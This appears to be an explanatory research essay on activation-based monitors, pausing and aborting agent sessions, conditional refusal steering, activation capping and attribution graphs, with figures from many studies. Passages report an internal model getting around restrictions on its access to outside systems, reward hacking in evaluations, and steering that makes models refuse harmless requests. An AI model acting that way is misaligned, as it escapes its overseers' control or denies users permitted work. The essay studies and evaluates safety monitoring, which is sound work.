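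A monitor that only needs to inform people can let the work finish. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published research in September 2026 on using internal representations to detect reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) during evaluations. In an evaluation, a monitor can mark a run as suspect and let it continue, so a false alarm only means that someone takes a second look at a transcript. Goodfire has also described cyber monitors for Kimi K3 that run inside the serving engine, but it has not openly released that integration, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. If a false alarm stops live work, the user loses the task.

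A pause is a compromise between observing an agent and aborting its work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that works unattended for long periods, which OpenAI built after the model got around restrictions on its access to outside systems. The monitor reviews the whole course of a session, can pause it, and alerts the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. OpenAI doesn't say that this monitor reads activations, but the same response would work with a probe.

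Pausing flagged sessions instead of aborting them can save a lot of time. Suppose a service runs 10,000 harmless agent sessions a day and its monitor flags 0.56% of them, Iris's rate on SWE-chat. If each abort wastes an hour of work, the service loses 56 hours a day, compared with about nine if each session is instead paused for ten minutes until someone resumes it. A paused agent can resume the task where it stopped, though it may still miss a deadline or hold a file that others need.

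Who should be allowed to resume a paused session depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect misbehavior by the model or by the user. OpenAI was guarding against a model that exceeds its user's instructions, so it makes sense to ask the user. Iris is meant to detect users who misuse the model, and an attacker would just press "continue". A misuse monitor therefore needs a reviewer who works for the operator, which makes every pause slower and more expensive. This may explain why services that screen the public tend to block or reroute requests instead of pausing.

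### Stopping more than one session

No publicly described system appears to automatically shut down more than one request or session because of an activation reading. Undercurrent's only intervention is to abort a single request. Iris flags individual conversations, GAVEL's rules act on the conversation that triggered them, and Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 block or reroute requests.

The closest case is OpenAI's monitoring of its own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run on every token the company's most capable models produce when they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning more closely. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the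 system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

People decide whether to stop the agent, so this isn't a closed loop. But an undecided team has to pause the work, much as a fail-closed system aborts a request when its probe is late. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first concern, so up to an hour may pass before anyone stops the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, far more than a probe alone would use.

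Per-token error rates suggest why a developer would accept that drawback. Even at one false alarm in 2.4 million tokens, a training run that samples a billion tokens would produce about 400 false alarms, and if the probe triggered a shutdown directly, each one would halt the run. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists both automated safeguards and human review as possible responses to an alert, and describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep people involved when one wrong reading could stop weeks of work.

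## Steering that switches on when a reading crosses a threshold

When a reading crosses a threshold, a system can change the model's activations without stopping or pausing its work. Anthropic listed this as one of the methods for the hidden safeguard it withdrew from Fable 5. The published designs differ mainly in how large a change they make. Some switch a fixed change on or off, while others make the change larger as the reading gets worse.

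### A switch for refusals

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to the activations on every input, so a vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests makes it refuse harmless ones too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a condition:

h′ = h + f(s)·α·v

Here v is the refusal vector and α its strength. The switch f(s) is 1 when the trigger fires and 0 otherwise. The reading s compares h with a second vector c, the condition vector. The paper defines s as the cosine similarity between h and the part of h that lies along c, which works out to

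s = |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between h and c

If c = (1, 0), then h = (0.6, 0.8) gives s = 0.6, and so does h = (−0.6, 0.8). An activation that points away from c scores the same as one that points towards it. (In practice the researchers also squash the projection before comparing it.)

To find c for harmfulness, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, matched each with an everyday instruction from the public Alpaca dataset, and took the direction that best separated the two sets of activations. A search then chose the layer, the threshold, and whether the trigger should fire above or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the search chose layer 7 and a trigger that fires when s is below 0.048. This trigger may separate the training prompts well, but it fires when the activation is almost at right angles to the "harmful" vector, not when the two are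 similar.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

These gains are large and the drawback is small. But the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, as did the harmless half of the training data, and few everyday instructions resemble a dangerous request.

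Lee and colleagues also reversed the threshold comparison so that a model refused everything except one topic, which would suit a health assistant. The model then refused topics missing from the training data too, such as gambling and financial advice, because they didn't match the permitted topic. A reversed trigger therefore tends to refuse unfamiliar requests, which an ordinary harm trigger tends to let through. Reversal worked better for topics that are distinct from others, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions, which overlap with many other subjects.

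### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *PatchBench*. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered, then had a language model write 29 related prompts for each. Nineteen were harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, five were harmless requests with the same structure, and five were harmless requests that reused the alarming words. The table shows how conditional steering changed refusals and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

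| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours refused | MMLU, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% → 82.5% | 1.4% → 17.6% | −3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2% → 67.5% | 0.8% → 8.6% | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 2.9% → 29.2% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% → 58.5% | 1.2% → 23.2% | −0.5 |

The condition helps, since without it the four models refused between 33% and 72% of the harmless neighbours. But a developer who checked Llama only on MMLU would have concluded that the steering had almost no side effects, when it was refusing more than a quarter of nearby harmless questions. The losses came more from requests with the same structure on Llama, and more from requests with the same words on Gemma, so both structure and vocabulary can set off such a trigger by mistake.

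AlphaSteer, a newer method, shows the opposite pattern on Mistral. The steered model refused only 4.2% of the harmless neighbours, but its MMLU score fell by 10.3 points, so neither test can replace the other.

### A floor under one direction

Activation capping is gentler. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, wanted to stop models from drifting out of their usual helpful manner during long or emotional conversations. They had three models answer 240 questions, both normally and while playing 275 characters such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant. Subtracting the average role-playing activation from the average ordinary one gave a direction v, the Assistant Axis. Capping then keeps the activation from falling too low along it:

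h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1 and τ is the floor. If τ = 5 and the projection h·v is 3, the formula adds 2v, raising the projection to 5. A projection of 7 stays as it is. Capping makes only a small change when the projection is just below the floor, such as 0.1 for a projection of 4.9, whereas Lee and colleagues' switch would apply its full push to an input that barely crossed the threshold.

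Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded projections, which they note is close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers. If ordinary projections spread evenly around that average, the cap adjusts nearly half of them, so it operates routinely rather than only in rare emergencies.

The researchers capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 attempts to obtain harmful answers by having the model play a character, harmful responses fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and a few improved. Because they chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, the results probably slightly overstate how well the method works.

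They also replayed several conversations with the cap on. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and said they wanted to leave the world behind. Without the cap, the model had endorsed this. With it, the model suggested that the user seek contact with other people, and treated later messages as signs of serious distress.

The reading's label is only partly accurate. Projections on the axis correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Qwen playing an angel was about as far from the Assistant as Qwen playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Requests for a particular voice in creative writing also lowered the projection, so the cap would affect a novelist's draft as well as a dangerous conversation. None of the four ability tests measures creative writing, where I would expect the cap to reduce performance.

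### An English floor in other languages

Lu and colleagues built their axis and floor from English text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the procedure for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Two separate English runs gave axes with a cosine similarity of 0.969, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between the English axis and those of the other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. At the Swahili value, a push of length 1 along the English axis moves the activation only 0.38 along the Swahili axis and 0.93 at right angles to it.

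The floor transferred even worse. The model's average ordinary state was above the English floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The cap would therefore raise the model's normal state in those 30 languages, generally by the most in languages with the least text on the web.

Some of that push may be useful. Earlier work found that models comply with harmful requests more often in such languages, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that a model's ordinary state in them is already closer to role-playing. But a Swahili speaker asking about crop prices would get a correction that an English speaker asking the same thing would not. The researchers measured where the activations lie but did not assess the capped answers, so the practical damage is unknown. They recommend considering a separate threshold for each language.

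### Setting the strength from the reading

Capping removes the whole shortfall at once. A feedback controller can remove any fraction k of it. If e is the distance from the target, then after one correction

e_next = (1 − k)·e

Starting from an error of 8, four choices of k give very different results.

| k | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
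| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 |

If each correction is k times the current error, the error shrinks toward zero for any k between 0 and 2. At k = 2.5, each correction overshoots by 1.5 times the error it was meant to fix, so after ten steps the error is about 58 times its original size, even if every reading is perfectly accurate.

In a language model, each layer also transforms the error before the next correction. If a layer multiplies the error by A, the rule becomes e_next = A·(1 − k)·e. With a correction strength of k = 0.5, the error halves at each step when A = 1 but grows by half when A = 3, so a strength that is safe in one part of a model may be unsafe in another.

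Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, point out a further weakness. If something keeps adding to the error, a proportional correction never removes it entirely. With k = 0.5 and a disturbance of 1 at each step, the error settles at 2, where the correction exactly balances the disturbance. Engineers usually fix this by also correcting for the accumulated past error, and then damp the result by reacting to how fast the error is changing:

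u(n) = K_p·e(n) + K_i·(e(0) + … + e(n−1)) + K_d·(e(n) − e(n−1))

Here u is the correction at layer n, and K_p, K_i and K_d set the weights of its three parts. With K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0, the error in the same example falls from 8 past zero to about −1.1, then returns to zero. The K_d term is meant to limit that overshoot.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to 0.5% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% for Llama-3-8B, while MMLU scores fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only the proportional term, toxic continuations fell to 0.7% and 1.2%, and the error ranges overlap, so most of the benefit came from steering layer by layer rather than from the extra terms.

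Nguyen and colleagues call their design closed-loop, but its feedback runs from layer to layer and uses averages over a training dataset to produce a set of steering vectors. The system then applies those vectors without checking how far a particular user's request is from the target, so a pharmacist's question and a threat get the same correction.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, do read each input. At every layer and token, their method computes

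h′ = h + (c·h + b)·d

where d is the steering direction, taken from a probe, and c and b are learned numbers that turn the current activation into a strength. They trained c and b on ten example answers per task and tested four models on 11 tasks, including refusing unsafe requests, writing C++ and shifting sentiment. The method beat fixed-strength steering in nearly every combination of model and task. It could even make one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative.

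A competing method, which uses a probe to raise or lower a preset steering strength, did no better than keeping that strength constant. So making steering depend on the input doesn't necessarily improve it.

There is no threshold here to keep the steering off harmless requests, so whether it stays small depends on c, which nobody has labelled. If c equals −k·d, each layer multiplies the error along d by (1 − k). The formula doesn't limit k, which could be 2.5 on an input unlike the ten examples. *DIAL* (2026) avoids that problem by combining the two ideas. A small network chooses a direction and a floor for each token, and the system moves the activation only as far as the floor, with an optional adjustment to its length.

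### When steering changes its own trigger

A probe that reads activations after steering has changed them no longer measures what the model would have done alone. Suppose a probe scores each token, and the system steers the next token whenever the score is above 0. In a harmful conversation, each token scores +1 without steering and −2 with it. The first token scores +1, so the system steers the second. The second scores −2, so the system leaves the third alone, and the score returns to +1. This pattern repeats, leaving half the answer unsteered.

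Now suppose steering raises the score by 3 instead, and the conversation is harmless, with an unsteered score of −1. One stray token scores +1, so the system steers the next token. Steering brings that token to +2, so the system steers the one after it too, and a single false reading keeps steering on permanently.

An operator who knows the size of the shift can correct for it. In the first example, the operator would lower the threshold from 0 to −3 while steering is on. Steering then stays on for a harmful conversation, which scores −2, and turns off for one that has become harmless, which scores −4. But the shift usually varies between inputs, because later layers transform it differently for each one.

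Steering can't directly change a probe's reading if the probe is in a layer below the steering. It can still change later readings indirectly, because the model takes its own earlier words as input. If steering produces "I can't help you build a bomb", the word "bomb" is now in the context, and a probe that responds to vocabulary may keep firing. In *DIAL*, steering affects later readings more directly, because the network takes the 16 most recent activations as input after they have been edited.

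Lee and colleagues' switch largely avoids the loop. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reimplemented the switch, explains that the code checks the condition in the earlier layers and only while the model processes the prompt. As a result, a false trigger lasts for the whole answer, and harm that first appears in the answer doesn't trigger the steering.

Capping can keep an alarm from going off even without a feedback loop. Once the cap is on, the projection can't fall below the floor, so a dashboard that records capped values will make the conversation look normal even when the user is in crisis. The operator needs to save the value from before the cap is applied.

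### Vectors that fail or push backwards

All of these designs assume that steering has its intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the effect of a steering vector varied greatly between inputs, and that for several concepts reasonable changes to the prompt made it fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that for a significant portion of inputs the vectors produced the opposite of the intended change. Part of the cause was that the models preferred certain answers, such as "A" over "B", whatever the question.

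An average can hide such reversals. If a vector raises honesty by 2 points on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 1 point on the other 30%, the average gain is 1.1 points, so the vector looks useful. But a trigger that fires mainly on that 30% would usually lower honesty.

More recent work shows that the success of steering can depend heavily on which activations are used to build the vector. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 20 targets, such as mentioning cats or using many emoji, and varied only the activations used. Vectors built by averaging activations over finished answers that showed the behaviour had a success rate of 19.8%, compared with 47.6% for vectors built from activations at the last token of a prompt that asked for it, just before the model would begin to answer. Each figure is the best result from a search over layers and steering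 strengths.

Here too, intervening on activations in which a behaviour is easy to detect was a poor way to produce it. Hsu and colleagues found the reverse for directions learned through fine-tuning, which steered well but detected their concepts only slightly better than random directions did.

*AxBench* (2025) compared steering with prompting. A judge model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing a concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two models.

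| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| FLAS, Jin and colleagues' method | 1.025 | 1.185 |

*Steering LLMs?* argues that the benchmark underestimated sparse autoencoders, and that they come close to LoRA when their features are better selected and labelled. That is a big improvement, though LoRA does worse than prompting on both models.

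FLAS steers in three small steps instead of one large one. At each step, a network computes a direction from a description of the concept and the current activation, then moves the activation part of the way. On concepts missing from its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 against 0.762 for prompting on the smaller model, but only 1.113 against 1.091 on the larger one. Prompting therefore no longer always beats steering. For many automatic systems, though, adding an instruction would still be a simpler response to a trigger, and it leaves a readable record of the change.

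### Wrong answers instead of refusals

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how steering with a refusal feature affects a model's other behavior. They found the feature by examining how Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then fixed the feature's activity at a high value on every input.

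| | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model refused none of the test questions. It got more of them wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. The problem isn't limited to steering for refusal, since amplifying a feature for philosophy could do even more damage and led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A system prompt about safety raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 69.5%, less than steering did, but left both ability scores within about a point of normal.

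Steering toward a harmless goal can also weaken a model's safety training, so developers need to repeat their safety tests with the steering switched on.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier triggers it. This protects most users from the accuracy loss that steering causes, but makes that loss harder to detect. Suppose the stronger setting switches on by mistake for 2% of mathematics questions. Accuracy on those questions falls from 82.5% to 35.6%, but average accuracy falls only to about 81.6%, which could be mistaken for noise.

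If a block misfires on 1,000 of those questions, 1,000 people get no answer and know it. If steering misfires on them, the model still answers all 1,000, but the number of correct answers falls from about 825 to about 356. About 469 people therefore get a wrong answer instead of a correct one, with nothing to indicate the error. Lee and colleagues' switch is safer in this respect when it works as intended, because a refusal vector that produces an actual refusal behaves much like a block. The risk is greatest when steering is strong enough to spoil the model's reasoning but too weak to make it refuse.

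To measure how much a false trigger worsens an answer, a developer can force the steering on for a set of ordinary questions and compare the answers with unsteered ones. A test with the trigger running normally would combine this effect with how often false triggers happen.

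## Attribution graphs that flag and correct reasoning errors

A steering system that reads one score can detect an error but not its cause. An attribution graph estimates which features led to an output, so it can also help identify which feature to change. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used such graphs to find mistakes in a model's written reasoning, then corrected two of the mistakes by changing a single feature each time. They call the method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification. If software both found and corrected the mistakes without a person, it would be a closed loop.

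### A graph for every step

The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, solving problems step by step. Each of its layers contains an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. The researchers replaced each MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the same input. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, and at most 128 of them are active on any token.

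The method freezes the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at the values they took on that input. One feature's direct influence on another is then its activity multiplied by a fixed weight, so a feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature adds 2 to it. The software works backwards from the most likely next tokens, and the researchers keep the features and links that account for about 80% of the influence.

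The attribution graph is built at the last token of a finished step, so it traces how the model predicts what follows, after any mistake in that step has already been written.

A classifier made of many small decision trees then predicts whether the step is correct from numbers that summarise its graph. These include the number of features, the model's uncertainty about the next token, how active and influential the features are, which layers they occupy, and how densely they connect. None of these numbers captures what a feature means, so replacing an "addition" feature with an equally active "multiplication" feature that has the same links would not change the classifier's output.

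### Detecting wrong steps

Zhao and colleagues tested the classifier on true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. They compared it with ten methods that use the model's output probabilities or activations. AUC here is the chance that a wrong step scores higher than a right one.

| | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
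| AUC, graph classifier | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| AUC, best other method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| False positives at 95% detection, graph classifier | 79% | 37% | 80% |
| False positives at 95% detection, best other method | 88% | 63% | 86% |

The graph classifier performs best in every comparison, and by a wide margin on arithmetic. Its lead held among expressions with the same number of operators, so the difficulty of longer problems alone doesn't explain it. Ordinary probes did barely better than chance, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.56. But those probes read only one layer, averaged over the step, and a better probe might close some of the gap.

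The arithmetic result depends more on the features' activity and influence than on the graph's connections. Removing the numbers that describe connections raised false positives only from 37% to 39%, while removing those that describe the features' activity and influence raised them to 49%.

Even the arithmetic classifier would be a poor trigger at this threshold. Of 10,000 steps, 120 are wrong. The classifier catches 114 of them but also wrongly flags about 3,660 correct ones, so only 3% of its flags are right. The test data were also cleaner than live data would be. For logic and arithmetic, the researchers kept only steps on which a language-model judge and a program agreed, and they discarded everything after the first mistake in each solution.

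The attribution graphs of wrong steps mostly fall within the range of correct ones, but some correct steps have graphs in a region where wrong steps don't appear. The graphs are therefore more promising for confirming that a step is correct than for detecting errors.

The classifier performed much worse on types of task it had not been trained on. The table gives AUCs, where a value below 0.5 is worse than guessing.

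| Training data | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

These tasks are closely related, since GSM8K problems are mostly arithmetic in words. Training on all three recovers most of the loss, so a developer can cover the tasks they think of, but a general assistant will get many others.

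Attribution graphs also seem to carry some information about errors outside mathematics. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built them for a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. Correct answers had deeper graphs with influence spread over more tokens, while wrong answers had shallower graphs that depended on a few. They used these differences to detect errors, and report that strengthening the question's influence on the answer reduced errors. However, they compared equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it is unclear how many false alarms the detector would raise at natural error rates.

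### Two corrected answers

In the first of Zhao and colleagues' corrections, the model had to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. The classifier flagged that step, and the researchers traced the flag to a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the mistake and held that feature at zero. This time, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147.

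The second expression was (-(5+(4\*9))). The model reached 41, then subtracted it from −1 to get −42. This time the classifier's most important features suggested that a multiplication signal was missing. The researchers amplified a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

They show only those two corrections and call the result a proof of concept. They don't report how many attempts failed, or what happens when they make the same changes during correct steps. They also don't compare the changes with having the model write the step again.

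The first correction could also have a less interesting explanation. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the choice of the next word, so holding it at zero may just have stopped the model from writing "Multiply", which left "Add" as the next best option. That would still fix the answer, but the cause of the mistake could lie several layers earlier.

### What automatic correction would need

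The two corrections require opposite actions. A rule that suppressed multiplication after every flag would have corrected the first answer but not the second. An automatic system would have to choose which feature to change, in which direction and by how much, without access to the right answer. Zhao and colleagues' classifier can't do this alone because it doesn't use the features' meanings, which a person supplied.

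The system would also have to delete the flagged step, change the feature and generate the step again, because the graph used to flag errors is built after the model writes a step. Building the graph before the step would avoid this, but on arithmetic it lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.86 and raised the false positive rate at 95% detection from 37% to 48%.

Because of false alarms, the change reduces errors overall only if it rarely spoils correct steps. In the arithmetic example, the system would alter 114 wrong steps and about 3,660 correct ones. Even if it repaired all 114, it would create more errors than it removed if it spoiled more than 3.1% of the correct steps it altered. If it repaired only half, the limit would be about 1.6%. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, amplifying a refusal feature damaged mathematics scores by far more than that.

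Attribution graphs also take time to compute. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that one graph takes from seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. At one minute per graph, checking a seven-step solution takes seven minutes. Zhao and colleagues present their method as a scientific instrument, not a verifier for products.

Arithmetic doesn't need this method, since a calculator can check each step with very little computation. The method would be more valuable for tasks that have no such check, but developers will find it hardest on those tasks to label errors and to tell whether a correction worked.

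### Finding a fact and editing it

Zhao and colleagues treat the successful corrections as evidence that the features helped cause the errors. Earlier work on editing facts shows why that inference is risky. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the inference on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact inside a model. In one example, a model given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The next step is to restore the original activations a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers brings "Seattle" back, those layers seem to hold the fact.

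They next edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, and repeated this at different layers. If a fact's location mattered for editing, edits should have worked best where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

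This is partly because average edit success exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, so a fact's location had little chance to make a difference. When an edit works in nearly any layer, its success can't confirm that a correction loop found the right one.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing problems. Tracing predicted how well edits worked in one that closely resembled tracing, where the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

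### A change that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer an explanation. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

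When the input is 1, the network gives h = (1, 0, 1). We can make it behave as if the input were 5 by setting the third unit to 5. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units also works. The two inputs differ by 4 on the first unit, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of the first two units. The result is h = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The network never uses this direction, even though you can read the input from its value and control the output by changing it. The patch takes information from a unit that can't affect anything and puts it into one that is normally inactive, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

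They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small as it chose which of two names should complete a sentence. In one MLP, they searched for the direction that would most change the choice. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that could not reach the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, the main channel that connects the layers, kept most of its effect in the same test, falling from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the average preference reverses.

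Makelov and colleagues also showed that the kind of fact edit Hase and colleagues used is roughly equivalent to patching one direction. An edit can therefore create a new route to the false answer in a layer that never stored the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition is too broad because it also counts some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of the argument for the three-unit network, where describing the hidden units in different coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one.

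A correction that acts through a route the model doesn't normally use is fine for a single answer, as long as the answer improves. But it puts the model into a state that normal operation never produces, so the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs is a weak guide to the side effects. It also leaves the original cause of the error in place.

### Scores that depend on the measurement

Researchers often cite a faithfulness score as evidence for a circuit. They switch off everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. For the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which handles the same name-choosing task, the original score was 87%.

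Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured that circuit in several reasonable ways. "Switching off" a component can mean replacing its activation with an average or with its value on another prompt. Researchers can switch off whole components or only the connections between them, at every token or only at selected ones. Depending on these choices, the score went above 100% or below 0%.

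The percentage also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4.0 higher than the wrong one on one prompt and 0.5 higher on another, while the circuit alone scores it 3.0 and 1.0 higher. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

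Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method, so a circuit can match the model on average but fail on many individual inputs. This matters more for a trigger than for a scientific description because a trigger acts on one input at a time.

When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define a circuit and to search for it, automatic methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly in tiny models with a known algorithm. They don't conclude that circuits are meaningless, but a circuit's score should be reported with the method used to calculate it.

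Standard benchmarks have since made methods easier to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared them on four tasks and five models. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's influence or learned which components to keep. The best method for finding a particular variable inside a model was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to look for a direction that has the desired effect. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, which is discouraging for a system that picks single features to change, though transcoder features may do better.

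A competition on the same benchmark brought further gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped find circuits, and that more flexible, non-linear methods helped find variables.

These are real improvements, but the benchmark scores a variable by changing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. A dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use, could pass that test. Makelov and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to find their misleading direction in GPT-2. A high score on this part of the benchmark is therefore better evidence that changing the variable can control the model's behaviour than that the model normally uses the variable.

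### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who helped develop attribution graphs, give the most direct statement of the method's limits in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

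In one successful example, the model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph suggested that it had first identified Texas. To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". They regard a graph that hasn't been tested this way as a hypothesis. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds similar graphs for an image generator, also warns that an internally consistent graph can mispredict the original model.

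The one-quarter figure describes human understanding, so it doesn't limit a statistical classifier like Zhao and colleagues'. It matters for correction, though, because a person or program must work out which feature to change. If the same share held for flagged errors, three in four would have no usable explanation.

Graphs also omit how the model selects which earlier words to attend to, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. In a multiple-choice question, a graph may show that the model copied the letter B but not why it picked out B. Lindsey and colleagues caution against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits, and see a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the important computation.

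Work from November 2026 identifies a more specific problem. Many sparse autoencoders keep only the k highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If a change elsewhere raises the third score to 3.1, that feature jumps from 0 to 3.1, and the one it displaces falls from 3.0 to 0. A standard graph treats the selected features as fixed, so it predicts no change in either.

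Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that in five pairs of sparse autoencoders for small models, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In one pair, the standard graph's typical error in predicting the effect was 0.74, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Selecting the features again after the change cut the error to 0.12.

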